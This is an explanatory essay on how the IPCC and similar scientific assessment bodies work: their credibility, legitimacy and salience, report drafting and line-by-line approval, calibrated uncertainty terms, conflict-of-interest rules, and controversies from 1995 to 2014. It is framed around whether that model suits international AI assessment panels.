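# The IPCC and other scientific assessment bodies, and whether their model transfers to AI

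## What a scientific assessment body does and how it is judged

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for people who have to make decisions. The experts do no new research for it. The best-known producer of such assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded in 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), its reports regularly inform governments about the science of climate change, its impacts and the options for limiting it or adapting to it, and they underlie the negotiations at UN climate conferences. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, traces the influence of the IPCC's design on an intergovernmental platform for biodiversity and on plans for panels on chemical pollution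 and drug-resistant infections.

Two international bodies now assess artificial intelligence (AI): the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Supporters and critics compare both with the IPCC, so it matters what an assessment body is for and what makes one good.

From the outside, scientific assessment can look like research, policy advice or regulation. For example, a research team studying methane leaks from gas wells flies sensors over a gas field and publishes how much escapes. An assessment panel reads that study alongside two hundred others, some of which disagree with it, and reports how much methane the industry probably emits, how sure the experts are and where they differ. An advisory committee recommends that the government cap leaks at a certain rate. A regulator turns the cap into a binding rule, inspects the wells and fines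 companies that break it. The same scientist might do all four jobs in one career, but only the committee tells a government what it ought to do, and only the regulator can compel anyone.

The IPCC reads and judges existing literature. It runs no climate models and takes no measurements, as its fact sheet on the literature it uses explains (IPCC, 2024). *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (Strengers, Meyer and colleagues, 2013) defines assessments as formal efforts to assemble "selected knowledge" in a form useful for decisions. Somebody therefore has to decide which studies count, and studies vary in how much checking they have had. In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to other specialists, who criticise it before the editor decides whether to publish. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Grey literature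 consists of reports that governments, companies or charities issue without a journal's peer review.

The IPCC did not originally separate assessment from policy advice, and the separation came about for political reasons. According to Hughes, its original mandate included making recommendations and suggesting elements for a future climate treaty. During the first assessment, which ended in 1990, one of its three working groups debated policy alternatives. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, several developing countries disliked this because participants from rich countries far outnumbered their own, and they did not want such a body to design the world's climate policy. In 1990 the UN moved the negotiations to a separate committee, and the IPCC continued to assess the science.

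The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, a review of assessments of global environmental change, distinguishes reports on how nature is changing and why from reports on how the change affects people and ecosystems. Reports of the first kind, such as those on the ozone layer, have a good record because scientists already agree on how to settle such questions. Reports of the second kind have done much worse because they depend on local knowledge that may never have been published in a journal, and because they have to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, which measurement can't settle.

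### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

Most writing on assessments judges them by three tests from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), by Cash, Clark and colleagues, who restated them in a widely used journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Information is credible if people see it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if they see the process that produced it as unbiased, fair and properly attentive to the interests and values of those it affects. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face. A forecast of the season's total rainfall, however accurate, has little salience for a farmer who must decide when to plant, because she needs to know when the rains will come.

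Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all perceptions, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Few readers can check the science themselves, and Cash and colleagues observe that people instead judge credibility by who took part, which organisations backed the work and whether "interests" seemed to steer it. They also argue that a report falling below the threshold on any one test is likely to have no effect, whatever its other merits. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which the governments it was meant for largely ignored because they had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen. Their example of weak legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were there.

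This scheme is based on case studies of groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and a county adviser spent decades bringing farmers, state officials, university economists and federal geologists together to model a shrinking aquifer. Farmers supplied the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, the geologists supplied the models and their own peer review, and everyone used the results. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer had no such go-between. By the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their own voters. The contrast suggests that the go-between helped, though Texas and Nebraska differ in other ways. Cash and colleagues also say they have found no formula for balancing the tests.

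Balancing these qualities is hard because raising one can lower another. Suppose thirty education ministries set up a panel to assess whether chatbots help or harm children who are learning to read. The first panel consists of twenty leading researchers who meet in private, take two years and exclude every study that lacks a control group. Their report has credibility, since other researchers admire it, but it lacks salience. The ministries hardly open it because they had to decide within a year whether to allow chatbots in classrooms, and it is mostly about laboratory tests.

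For the second report, the ministries choose the questions, set a nine-month deadline and comment on drafts, so the report covers what they need to know. But one ministry has just bought chatbots for all its schools, and its officials ask the panel to soften a paragraph about weaker readers. The panel changes nothing, but newspapers learn of the request and the public stops trusting the chapter. The ministries' involvement has made the report more salient but less credible, although the science is no worse than it would have been without them.

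Then teachers' unions and a group of poorer countries complain that nobody consulted them, and the panel admits members from both. This increases its legitimacy. The panel may also regain a little credibility, because teachers know how children use the software. But the larger group takes eighteen months, and ministries can't act on the wording its members finally accept.

People who have worked in such bodies describe the same tensions. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws on two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, in which scientists and officials described successes and failures in biodiversity assessments. Speed competed with quality control, and clear messages competed with honest accounts of uncertainty, because maps and charts circulate easily but often omit the error bars. A sample this small can show which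 tensions practitioners notice, but it is weak evidence of how often they make an assessment fail. In a larger-scale case, the IPCC's 2007 report left out some extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Mahony cites scientists who thought this a disservice to coastal officials, for whom even unlikely disasters are worth knowing about.

### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

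In 2013 the IPCC described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". In practice, it tries to manage the tension between science and politics by making conditional statements. It can report that holding warming to a given level would require emissions to fall by a given amount, and what several ways of doing so would cost. Governments decide whether to aim for that level and how to reach it.

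Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long written on climate policy, thinks the formula is sound in principle but hard to live up to. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists choose how they engage with politics and that the choice has consequences. The book describes four roles they can take, using the example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A "pure scientist" talks only about the characteristics of a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" answers whatever factual questions the visitor asks. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out all the restaurants so that the visitor can choose according to taste. Pielke considers open advocacy part of a healthy democracy but condemns "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert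 pushes one option while claiming only to report the facts.

In a later essay under the same title, Pielke adds that a single expert can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He thinks the job is best done by a committee with authority and good links to policymakers. The IPCC is close to that description, which makes him more disappointed with it. In *To assess or to advocate*, he objects that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, used a speech at the 2024 UN climate conference to promote wind and solar power and to encourage countries to join a pledge on methane. He also quotes an IPCC press release that he finds indistinguishable from a campaign group's. The speech does go beyond conditional statements, but it is weaker evidence about the assessments themselves, and Pielke judges that the IPCC's working group on physical science largely kept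 to its mandate in the latest round. He alleges that the other two groups engaged in advocacy and were captured by a narrow set of experts, but in that essay he gives no passages to support the charge.

Pielke's complaint assumes that a neutral list of options exists and that the IPCC has strayed from it. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading figure in science and technology studies (the study of how scientific knowledge is produced and gains authority), doubts this. Pielke cites travel websites such as Expedia as everyday examples of honest brokers, but somebody decides which airlines such a site lists, whether it includes trains and which results come first.

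In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book, Jasanoff (2008) questions his distinction between "tornado politics", where people share a goal and need facts, and "abortion politics", where they disagree about values and more facts will not help. She argues that knowledge keeps moving questions from one kind to the other. Burning fossil fuel was once a private habit, but climate science has made it a matter of public harm. She also denies that experts always help by widening the options. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing experiments on human embryos only up to 14 days old. By narrowing the options, its experts gave a bitterly divided public a rule it could accept.

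These objections rest on an argument that Jasanoff calls co-production, which holds that people's ways of knowing the world are inseparable from the ways they seek to organise and control it. Her edited volume *States of Knowledge* (2004) develops the argument through studies of scientific and political institutions. For example, when scientists average the temperature of the whole planet into one number, they describe a problem that no single country can manage, and a world body to manage it begins to look natural. The number is accurate, but using it favours certain politics, and using other accurate numbers, such as emissions per person since 1850, would favour different ones.

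The IPCC's history gives her view a good deal of support. Its 2001 report included a chart, now known as the "burning embers", whose colours deepen as rising temperatures bring on different kinds of harm. The UN climate treaty commits countries to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate, and the chart was meant to help governments decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. According to Mahony, a US government reviewer thought that even suggesting the evidence could inform such a judgement came too close to prescription, while others found the chart too cautious. When the authors revised it for the next report, a US reviewer called the treatment almost "theological", and a German one wanted more about the emerging target of 2°C. These reviewers had read the same draft but disagreed about where science stops, and no international rule exists that could have settled the question.

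The options a report presents can also imply a preference. The IPCC's 2014 report included many scenarios that met climate targets by relying on the barely proven technology of growing plants for fuel, burning them and burying the carbon dioxide. The report did not recommend this, but the technology has appeared increasingly in national plans since 2015, and Mahony suggests that its inclusion in authoritative scenarios may have made it seem indispensable. The scenarios' influence is uncertain, because governments that had just promised to limit warming had their own reasons to look for ways of removing carbon.

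In the American Scientist review, Jasanoff still sees great value in committees that examine facts dispassionately, provided that their membership passes democratic tests of balance and fair representation. She would have them act as honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, open about the limits of what they know. Her dispute with Pielke is therefore about safeguards. He relies on the discipline of the experts, while she also wants outsiders to be able to question how the experts framed the problem. Both positions are compatible with the National Academies review's suggestion that those who commission an assessment should help set its questions but must not appear to control it, and that where governments review the text, the scientists should keep a veto over its scientific content.

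### Assessing a technology that is still changing

New technologies also pose a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society could still change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, factories, laws, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. His example is the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission looked into its dangers and worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could measure what cars would do to cities until the cities already depended on them.

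An assessment body faces Collingridge's dilemma when it chooses the timing of a report. If it reports early, it has few good studies to assess and its credibility suffers. If it waits for better ones, the decisions that mattered may have passed, and Cash and colleagues note that late information can lack salience and so fail to influence action. Collingridge advised accepting ignorance and preferring decisions that are easy to recognize as mistakes and easy to reverse. On that view, an early assessment can be useful without a forecast if it identifies which choices would be hard to undo.

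The dilemma has exceptions, because a technology can still be easy to control late when little else depends on it. Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had been used in refrigerators and foams for decades when governments acted against them, and the solution was mostly to find substitutes. The National Academies review notes that this affected a few industries but not the general public.

General-purpose AI will probably be hard to assess. The term covers AI models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the same model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools at once. AI agents, which usually have such a model at their core, pursue a goal through many steps and use tools such as a web browser with little human direction. The makers of a technology also tend to know the most about it. The National Academies review warns that their information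 may be proprietary, so a panel that asks for it can end up giving some participants an advantage over their competitors.

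## The IPCC: how a report is written, reviewed and approved

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 partly because some of them distrusted the advice on climate change that they were already getting. In 1985, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, convened a meeting of scientists at Villach in Austria. The scientists concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. In 1986 the three organisations set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it.

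Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and later became the IPCC's first chair, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle" (quoted in Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). In 1987 a private foundation paid for workshops under the group's name, where participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not support such a general limit, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable was a value judgement.

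The decisive push came from the United States, where experts disagreed. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency described potentially catastrophic warming, while a National Research Council assessment advised waiting for better evidence. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, who had just helped to negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer, later wrote to the US Secretary of State urging action on climate. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* reports that the Department of Energy rejected the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. The US agencies compromised by recommending that an "intergovernmental mechanism" assess the science, and the WMO's executive council adopted that phrase in May 1987. The UN General Assembly endorsed the new panel in December 1988 in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*.

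The IPCC is intergovernmental, meaning that its members are states rather than individual scientists. No earlier assessment on this scale had worked that way, and Skodvin thinks US politics largely explains the choice. She considers it likely that Washington wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions, and the United States went on to chair the working group that first took up that subject. Bolin had a different reason. When a colleague doubted the value of another assessment, he replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. An intergovernmental body could therefore appeal both to governments that hoped to slow action on emissions and to poor countries that wanted a voice. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the climate treaty, later told Agrawala that the design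 had educated many officials about the problem and made them readier to negotiate.

### The organisation and its money

The plenary, in which every member government has a seat, decides what the IPCC does. Hughes counted 195 members in 2025. The members meet about twice a year, choose by consensus which reports to produce, and elect the Bureau, a few dozen scientists who lead the work for a cycle of five to eight years. Each government also names a "focal point", an official or office that passes on drafts, circulates calls for nominations, and sends back comments.

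The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways of limiting it. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions. Two co-chairs from the Bureau lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and a technical support unit of five to ten people coordinates the authors and keeps the schedule.

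The technical support unit usually comes with the developed country's co-chair, because that country's government pays for it. Hughes finds that nearly all this support has historically been housed in that co-chair's institution, and that the co-chair's scientific priorities and research networks have therefore dominated the reports. The IPCC has lately tried harder to give the other co-chair equal help. The secretariat has little influence on content. Its 15 or so staff at the WMO in Geneva organise meetings, manage funds and publicise the results.

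Governments contribute voluntarily to the IPCC's Trust Fund, which mainly pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition, such as former communist states, to attend meetings. In 2025 the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, and its balance fell to 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). At that rate the money would last between four and five years, but costs rise as drafting gets under way. UNEP's director told the plenary in March 2026 that the fund would soon run out (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) links the pressure on the budget to the withdrawal of the United States. By the mid-year Bonn climate talks, governments had paid only 19% of the approved 2026 budget, according to the Pacific news agency PINA.

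These sums leave out most of what a report costs. Governments provide offices, meeting places and staff, and the hundreds of scientists who write the chapters volunteer their time. Hughes points out that relying on volunteers favours people at well-funded universities, who can more easily spare the time and have access to the journals they must read.

### From outline to final draft

Working Group I took more than four years to produce the physical science report it finished in August 2021. According to the IPCC, participants at a scoping meeting in Addis Ababa drafted the outline in May 2017, and the plenary approved it that September. The working group's bureau (its co-chairs and vice-chairs) chooses who attends a scoping meeting, but under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018) only the plenary can decide to produce a report and set its scope, schedule and budget.

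Governments can and do rewrite the outline at this point. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates checking each term for what it might imply elsewhere. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel", and others have opposed mentioning national climate pledges because UN negotiators were still arguing about them. But an approved outline contains only chapter titles and short lists of topics, so it leaves authors a good deal of freedom.

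Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors. Some governments pass on every application they receive and others screen them first, so a scientist's chances can depend on where she works. The working group's bureau selects the authors, may add people who were not nominated but whose publications it knows, and reports to the plenary on how it chose. It has to consider expertise, range of views, region, gender and previous experience of the IPCC, and each chapter should normally have at least two authors from developing countries. The teams may include experts from industry and charities, according to the IPCC's (2024) fact sheet on authors.

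For the 2021 report the bureau selected 234 people from 64 countries, according to the IPCC. Of these, 31 were coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter, 167 were lead authors, who write its sections, and 36 were review editors, who oversee the handling of comments. About 41% of the 234 came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 28% were women. Another 615 contributing authors supplied data, graphs or paragraphs on request, and lead authors were free to edit or merge this material.

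For the seventh assessment, now in progress, the three working groups chose 664 people from a larger pool of 3,771 nominees. The IPCC (2025) reports that 51% of those chosen come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the sixth assessment, and that 46% are women, up from 33%.

The authors prepare the first draft from published research. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use grey literature if they check its quality themselves. They cannot cite blogs, social media or broadcasts, and can only rarely cite newspapers. Where two views both have significant scientific support, they must describe both. The 2021 report drew on more than 14,000 publications, all available by the cutoff date of 31 January that year.

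Experts review the first draft, and governments receive it only for information. Any expert can register to review. In 2019 reviewers of the Working Group I draft had eight weeks and sent 23,462 comments. The authors then wrote a second draft of the chapters, while the co-chairs were responsible for the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments reviewed both drafts from March to June 2020, with extra time because of the pandemic, and sent 51,387 comments. Each government has to combine its ministries' views into a single set of comments.

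Reviewers can propose any change to these two drafts, but the authors decide whether to make it. The authors must answer every comment in writing and give a reason if they reject it. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who may not write or review it. They check that the authors have considered each substantive comment and that the text reflects real scientific controversies. A review editor who finds an answer inadequate can press the authors and report the matter to the working group, but the lead authors remain responsible for the text. If significant differences of opinion remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

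In May and June 2021, governments commented once more, on the summary alone. Their 3,158 comments brought the total to 78,007 (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC's *Preface* to the 2021 report attributes these to 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the member governments. The total does not measure how much the comments improved the text, but readers can examine that for themselves because the IPCC publishes the first two drafts, the comments and the authors' replies along with the final report. Until then the drafts are confidential, and reviewers may not quote them.

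### Line-by-line approval

The Summary for Policymakers is the only part of a working group's report that governments negotiate sentence by sentence. In person, this usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, the authors and Bureau members sit on a podium, and a screen shows each sentence with the proposed changes marked. In 2021 governments negotiated online for the first time, from 26 July to 6 August, and spent more than 186 hours in meetings.

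De Pryck reports that most of the delegates' requests make the text clearer, and that some make abstract statements more concrete. When only a few countries object to a sentence, the chair may send them to a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in a separate room and is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The number of these groups grows towards the end of the week, which must be hard on a delegation of one or two people. A small number of countries generally dominate the discussion. If nobody asks to speak when the sentence returns to the plenary, the chair treats it as agreed.

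When a delegate wants to change "very likely" to "likely" in a draft sentence, the chapter authors can refuse if their chapter supports the stronger term. If the delegate asks for a caveat instead, the authors can look for one in the chapter and suggest wording that reflects it. If neither side gives way, the plenary can delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or in the meeting's minutes. Delegates usually prefer the minutes, because few governments want the summary to name them as objectors.

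In practice, authors have more power to refuse unsupported wording than the IPCC's written procedures give them. The procedures require the summary to be consistent with the chapters and say that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to ensure this. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* says that authors can veto any text they think is inaccurate. De Pryck's account suggests that they have a veto in effect, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. However, authors are under strong pressure to compromise, and they have no similar power to prevent deletions. In 2014, some of them saved a paragraph on climate justice only by threatening to resign. Such disputes have led critics to call the document a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them.

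The IPCC accepts these drawbacks because governments find it harder to disown a text that they have approved. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, interviewed nine IPCC contributors and concluded that the consensus with governments is arguably a greater achievement than the survey of research. Their small sample was skewed towards senior male physical scientists from richer countries. But their conclusion fits De Pryck's account, in which participants expect that nobody will reopen an approved finding in the UN climate negotiations.

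Governments "accept" the rest of the report, made up of the chapters and a longer technical summary, as a whole. This means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't negotiated its wording. The cover has to state that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail". The plenary of the whole IPCC then accepts it too, and can note disagreements but can't change the summary that the working group approved. An intermediate level, "adoption", applies to the synthesis report, which draws the three working groups together at the end of a cycle. Governments go through its longer text section by section and its summary line by line.

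After a chapter is accepted, its authors may change it only to correct grammar, make minor edits or bring it into line with the approved summary. Two rules limit the risk that diplomats could use this last allowance to rewrite the science. Changes to the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and authors must list every resulting chapter change in writing, as the IPCC (2024) notes in its fact sheet on approval.

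Anyone who later finds a mistake can report it to the secretariat. The current co-chairs consult the chapter's authors and, if they disagree over whether there is an error, bring in people who did not write the chapter. This procedure covers only errors the authors could have avoided with the information they had. New research can be included only in the next assessment, which may be several years away.

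### Calibrated uncertainty language

Words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers, so IPCC authors use terms with fixed meanings. The IPCC's guidance, written for the fifth assessment and kept for the sixth, distinguishes how well supported a finding is from how probable an outcome is.

Authors use a level of *confidence* to show how well grounded a finding is. They judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement among the studies is low, medium or high, then combine these judgements into one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. These levels do not stand for percentages, unlike *likelihood* terms, which authors use when they can put a probability on a result, whether from statistics, models or expert judgement.

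| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin toss shows why likelihood and confidence need separate scales. A fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. A forecast that a new crop will very likely fail might come from a single small trial, so confidence in it should be low even though the stated probability is high.

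The 2021 report's finding on equilibrium climate sensitivity uses both scales. This is the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. Physicists can calculate the direct effect of the gas quite accurately. But warming also changes water vapour, ice and clouds, which on balance add to the warming, and the effect of clouds is especially hard to estimate.

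Chapter 7 of the report, on the Earth's energy budget, estimated climate sensitivity from four kinds of evidence: the physics of these responses, the warming that instruments have recorded, the climates of the distant past, and "emergent constraints". An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across many climate models, between something observable today and the models' sensitivity. Researchers use the real observation to judge which sensitivities are plausible. The four kinds of evidence largely agreed. The chapter gave a best estimate of 3°C, with 2.5°C to 4°C as the likely range, 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range, and a value above 1.5°C as virtually certain. It gave high confidence to all these bounds except 5°C, which received medium confidence because the evidence could not rule out higher values.

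The Summary for Policymakers reports the same best estimate and the same two ranges, with high confidence for 2°C and medium confidence for 5°C. It leaves out the statement about 1.5°C and most of the reasoning, but references in curly brackets point to the chapter, as they do throughout the summary. It also compares these figures with the previous assessment, published in 2013, which gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate.

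"Very likely" here means a probability of at least 90% that the true value lies between 2°C and 5°C. "Likely" means at least 66% for the narrower range of 2.5°C to 4°C, so a planner who treated those figures as firm limits could be ignoring up to a one-in-three chance that the value lies outside them. "High confidence" in the lower bound of the very likely range means that several different kinds of evidence support it. "Medium confidence" in the upper bound means that the evidence for it is weaker, which matters to anyone preparing for the worst case. In the approval session, delegates could ask for a clearer sentence or an added comparison, but they could not narrow the range without support in chapter 7.

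### Conflicts of interest

The IPCC adopted its first formal policy on conflicts of interest in 2011, after an independent review recommended one in 2010. The current version, last amended in summer 2024 (IPCC, 2024), covers the Bureau, the lead authors of each chapter (including those who coordinate it), its review editors, and professional staff in the technical support units. They complete a disclosure form before taking up the role and report any changes every year. On the form they list jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony and positions on boards, including those of advocacy groups. They also state whether the work could affect the interests of close relatives or colleagues.

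The IPCC's conflict of interest policy defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. An engineer with a patent on a carbon capture method would have a conflict if she wrote about the method's cost, because the text could make her money. The policy treats a strong opinion as a bias, such as that of an economist who has long argued for a carbon tax but gains nothing from one. The IPCC deals with bias by putting people with different views on the same team. This lets experts with strong opinions take part, but it makes neutrality depend heavily on how well the bureaus balance the teams.

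Authors' conflict-of-interest forms go to the bureau of their working group, which must decide whether a conflict exists and whether the author can resolve it, for example by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. A conflict-of-interest committee judges candidates for the IPCC Bureau and takes difficult cases that the working groups refer to it. Authors can also ask it to review a decision. Its members are the elected IPCC leaders on the executive committee and two legal experts appointed by the WMO and UNEP. They must withdraw from any case about themselves.

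The forms and the records of deliberations are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle. The committee makes a conflict public only in the exceptional case where it lets an author with an unresolved conflict continue because nobody else could make the same contribution, and it must then give its reasons. Confidentiality probably makes scientists more willing to disclose their finances, especially since they are volunteers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the bureaus judge strictly or consistently.

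The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy doesn't require a disclosure form from contributing authors, expert reviewers, or the government delegates who approve the summary, even though the delegates' job is to represent their governments' interests. Under the policy, people who helped write a report should avoid approving it on a government's behalf.

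## Disputes that tested the IPCC, from 1995 to the present

Several of the IPCC's current rules are responses to past accusations against it. The earliest accusation of lasting importance concerned the second assessment, completed in 1995.

### The attribution chapter, 1995–1996

Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the writing of chapter 8 of the physical science report. The chapter assessed whether scientists could yet detect a change in the climate and attribute it to human activity. A rise in average temperature might have had natural causes, so the newest studies looked at patterns of change across the globe and up through the atmosphere. These patterns increasingly matched those that models predicted from greenhouse gases and sulphur pollution together.

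When governments met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording. The meeting tried many adjectives before accepting "discernible", which Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, proposed. The approved sentence reads, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." Over the next few days Santer revised the chapter in response to governments' written comments and the discussion in Madrid. He cut a concluding summary, which no other chapter had, and with it some blunt statements that no study had yet clearly tied the warming to greenhouse gases.

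The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Seitz had not worked on the report or attended the Madrid meeting. Santer and about forty colleagues replied that the changes were made in response to reviewers' comments, as the IPCC's procedures required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

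The critics could point to a letter the US State Department sent before Madrid, asking the working group's co-chair to keep the chapters open until after the meeting and to have authors modify them accordingly. The department did not tell the authors what to conclude. But scientists had changed a chapter after a meeting with diplomats, and outsiders could not easily see which comment had led to which change.

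Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider examined the affair in *Self-governance and peer review in science-for-policy* (2001). They found that Santer had broken no rules, but that the rules were vague about when review ended and a chapter became final. Schneider was not neutral, since he had worked on IPCC reports and attended the Madrid meeting, but the IPCC evidently saw the same problem. In 1999 it revised its procedures to create review editors and specify which changes authors may make after governments have accepted a chapter.

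Later research has supported the disputed sentence. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. By 2013 it considered it extremely likely that humans were the dominant cause, and in 2021 it concluded that humans had unequivocally warmed the climate.

### The Himalayan glaciers and the review of 2010

The IPCC's worst factual error was in the 2007 report on impacts. The chapter on Asia described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation charity WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one Indian glaciologist. None of these sources had published a calculation to support the date. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010), Graham Cogley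 and colleagues calculated that, to disappear by 2035, the glaciers would have to melt 25 times faster after 1999 than they had over the previous four decades.

Reviewers had questioned the draft's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. One pointed out that it conflicted with the next sentence, which had the glaciers shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The chapter's writing team left the passage essentially unchanged, and the review editors let it through. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist writing for Working Group I, later said that he had warned colleagues in 2006, too late for them to correct it. Working Group I's own chapter on snow and ice contained no such claim, but nobody had compared the two chapters.

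The claim never reached the Summary for Policymakers, so governments did not approve it line by line. Approval therefore does not catch errors in the thousands of statements that appear only in the chapters, where readers look for detail about a particular region.

The IPCC made its error about Himalayan glaciers more damaging by first dismissing criticism of it. In late 2009 an Indian government paper questioned the claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that authors had not applied its procedures properly. By then hackers had also released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and opponents of climate policy were citing both episodes as evidence of bad faith.

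In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council appointed a twelve-member committee chaired by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the committee's report, judged the process successful overall. It did not evaluate the science, which was outside the committee's task. Much of the criticism was about management. The IPCC had grown very large, but nobody had clear authority to act between plenaries, and it had no conflict of interest policy for its leaders or authors.

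The reviewers also thought the review editors were too weak. They found that Working Group II had attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that nobody could prove them wrong, and recommended that authors assign probabilities only to outcomes for which they had enough evidence.

The plenary acted on most of this between 2010 and 2012. It set up an executive committee, adopted the conflict of interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, tightened the rules on grey literature and limited future chairs to a single term. Pachauri, already in his second term, remained chair until 2015. The plenary did not appoint the executive director that Shapiro's committee wanted, and it kept outsiders off the executive committee. Governments accepted new duties for scientists more readily than stronger management that might act without government approval.

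### Country groups in the mitigation summary, 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the report on limiting climate change. The draft included figures showing how emissions had grown in each of the World Bank's four income groups. Most of the recent growth had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Several governments, mainly of developing countries, objected, and the plenary, which works by consensus, removed the figures. They remained in the technical summary and the chapters.

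The objection concerned the 1992 climate treaty, which lists the rich countries that must lead in cutting emissions. That list had changed little as other countries grew richer, and negotiators were due to agree a new deal in Paris the following year. A chart by current income suggests a new division of the work, while a chart of emissions since 1850, or of emissions per person, suggests one closer to the old.

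Three groups of authors published their interpretations of the dispute in the same July 2014 issue of *Science*. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed. They wanted researchers to develop ways of grouping countries that IPCC authors could defend more easily than income bands. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were less inclined to see the episode as political interference in science. They thought the IPCC authors had made a politically loaded choice without fully recognising it, and that delegates were entitled to react. They proposed that authors discuss such choices with governments earlier and show the data in more than one way.

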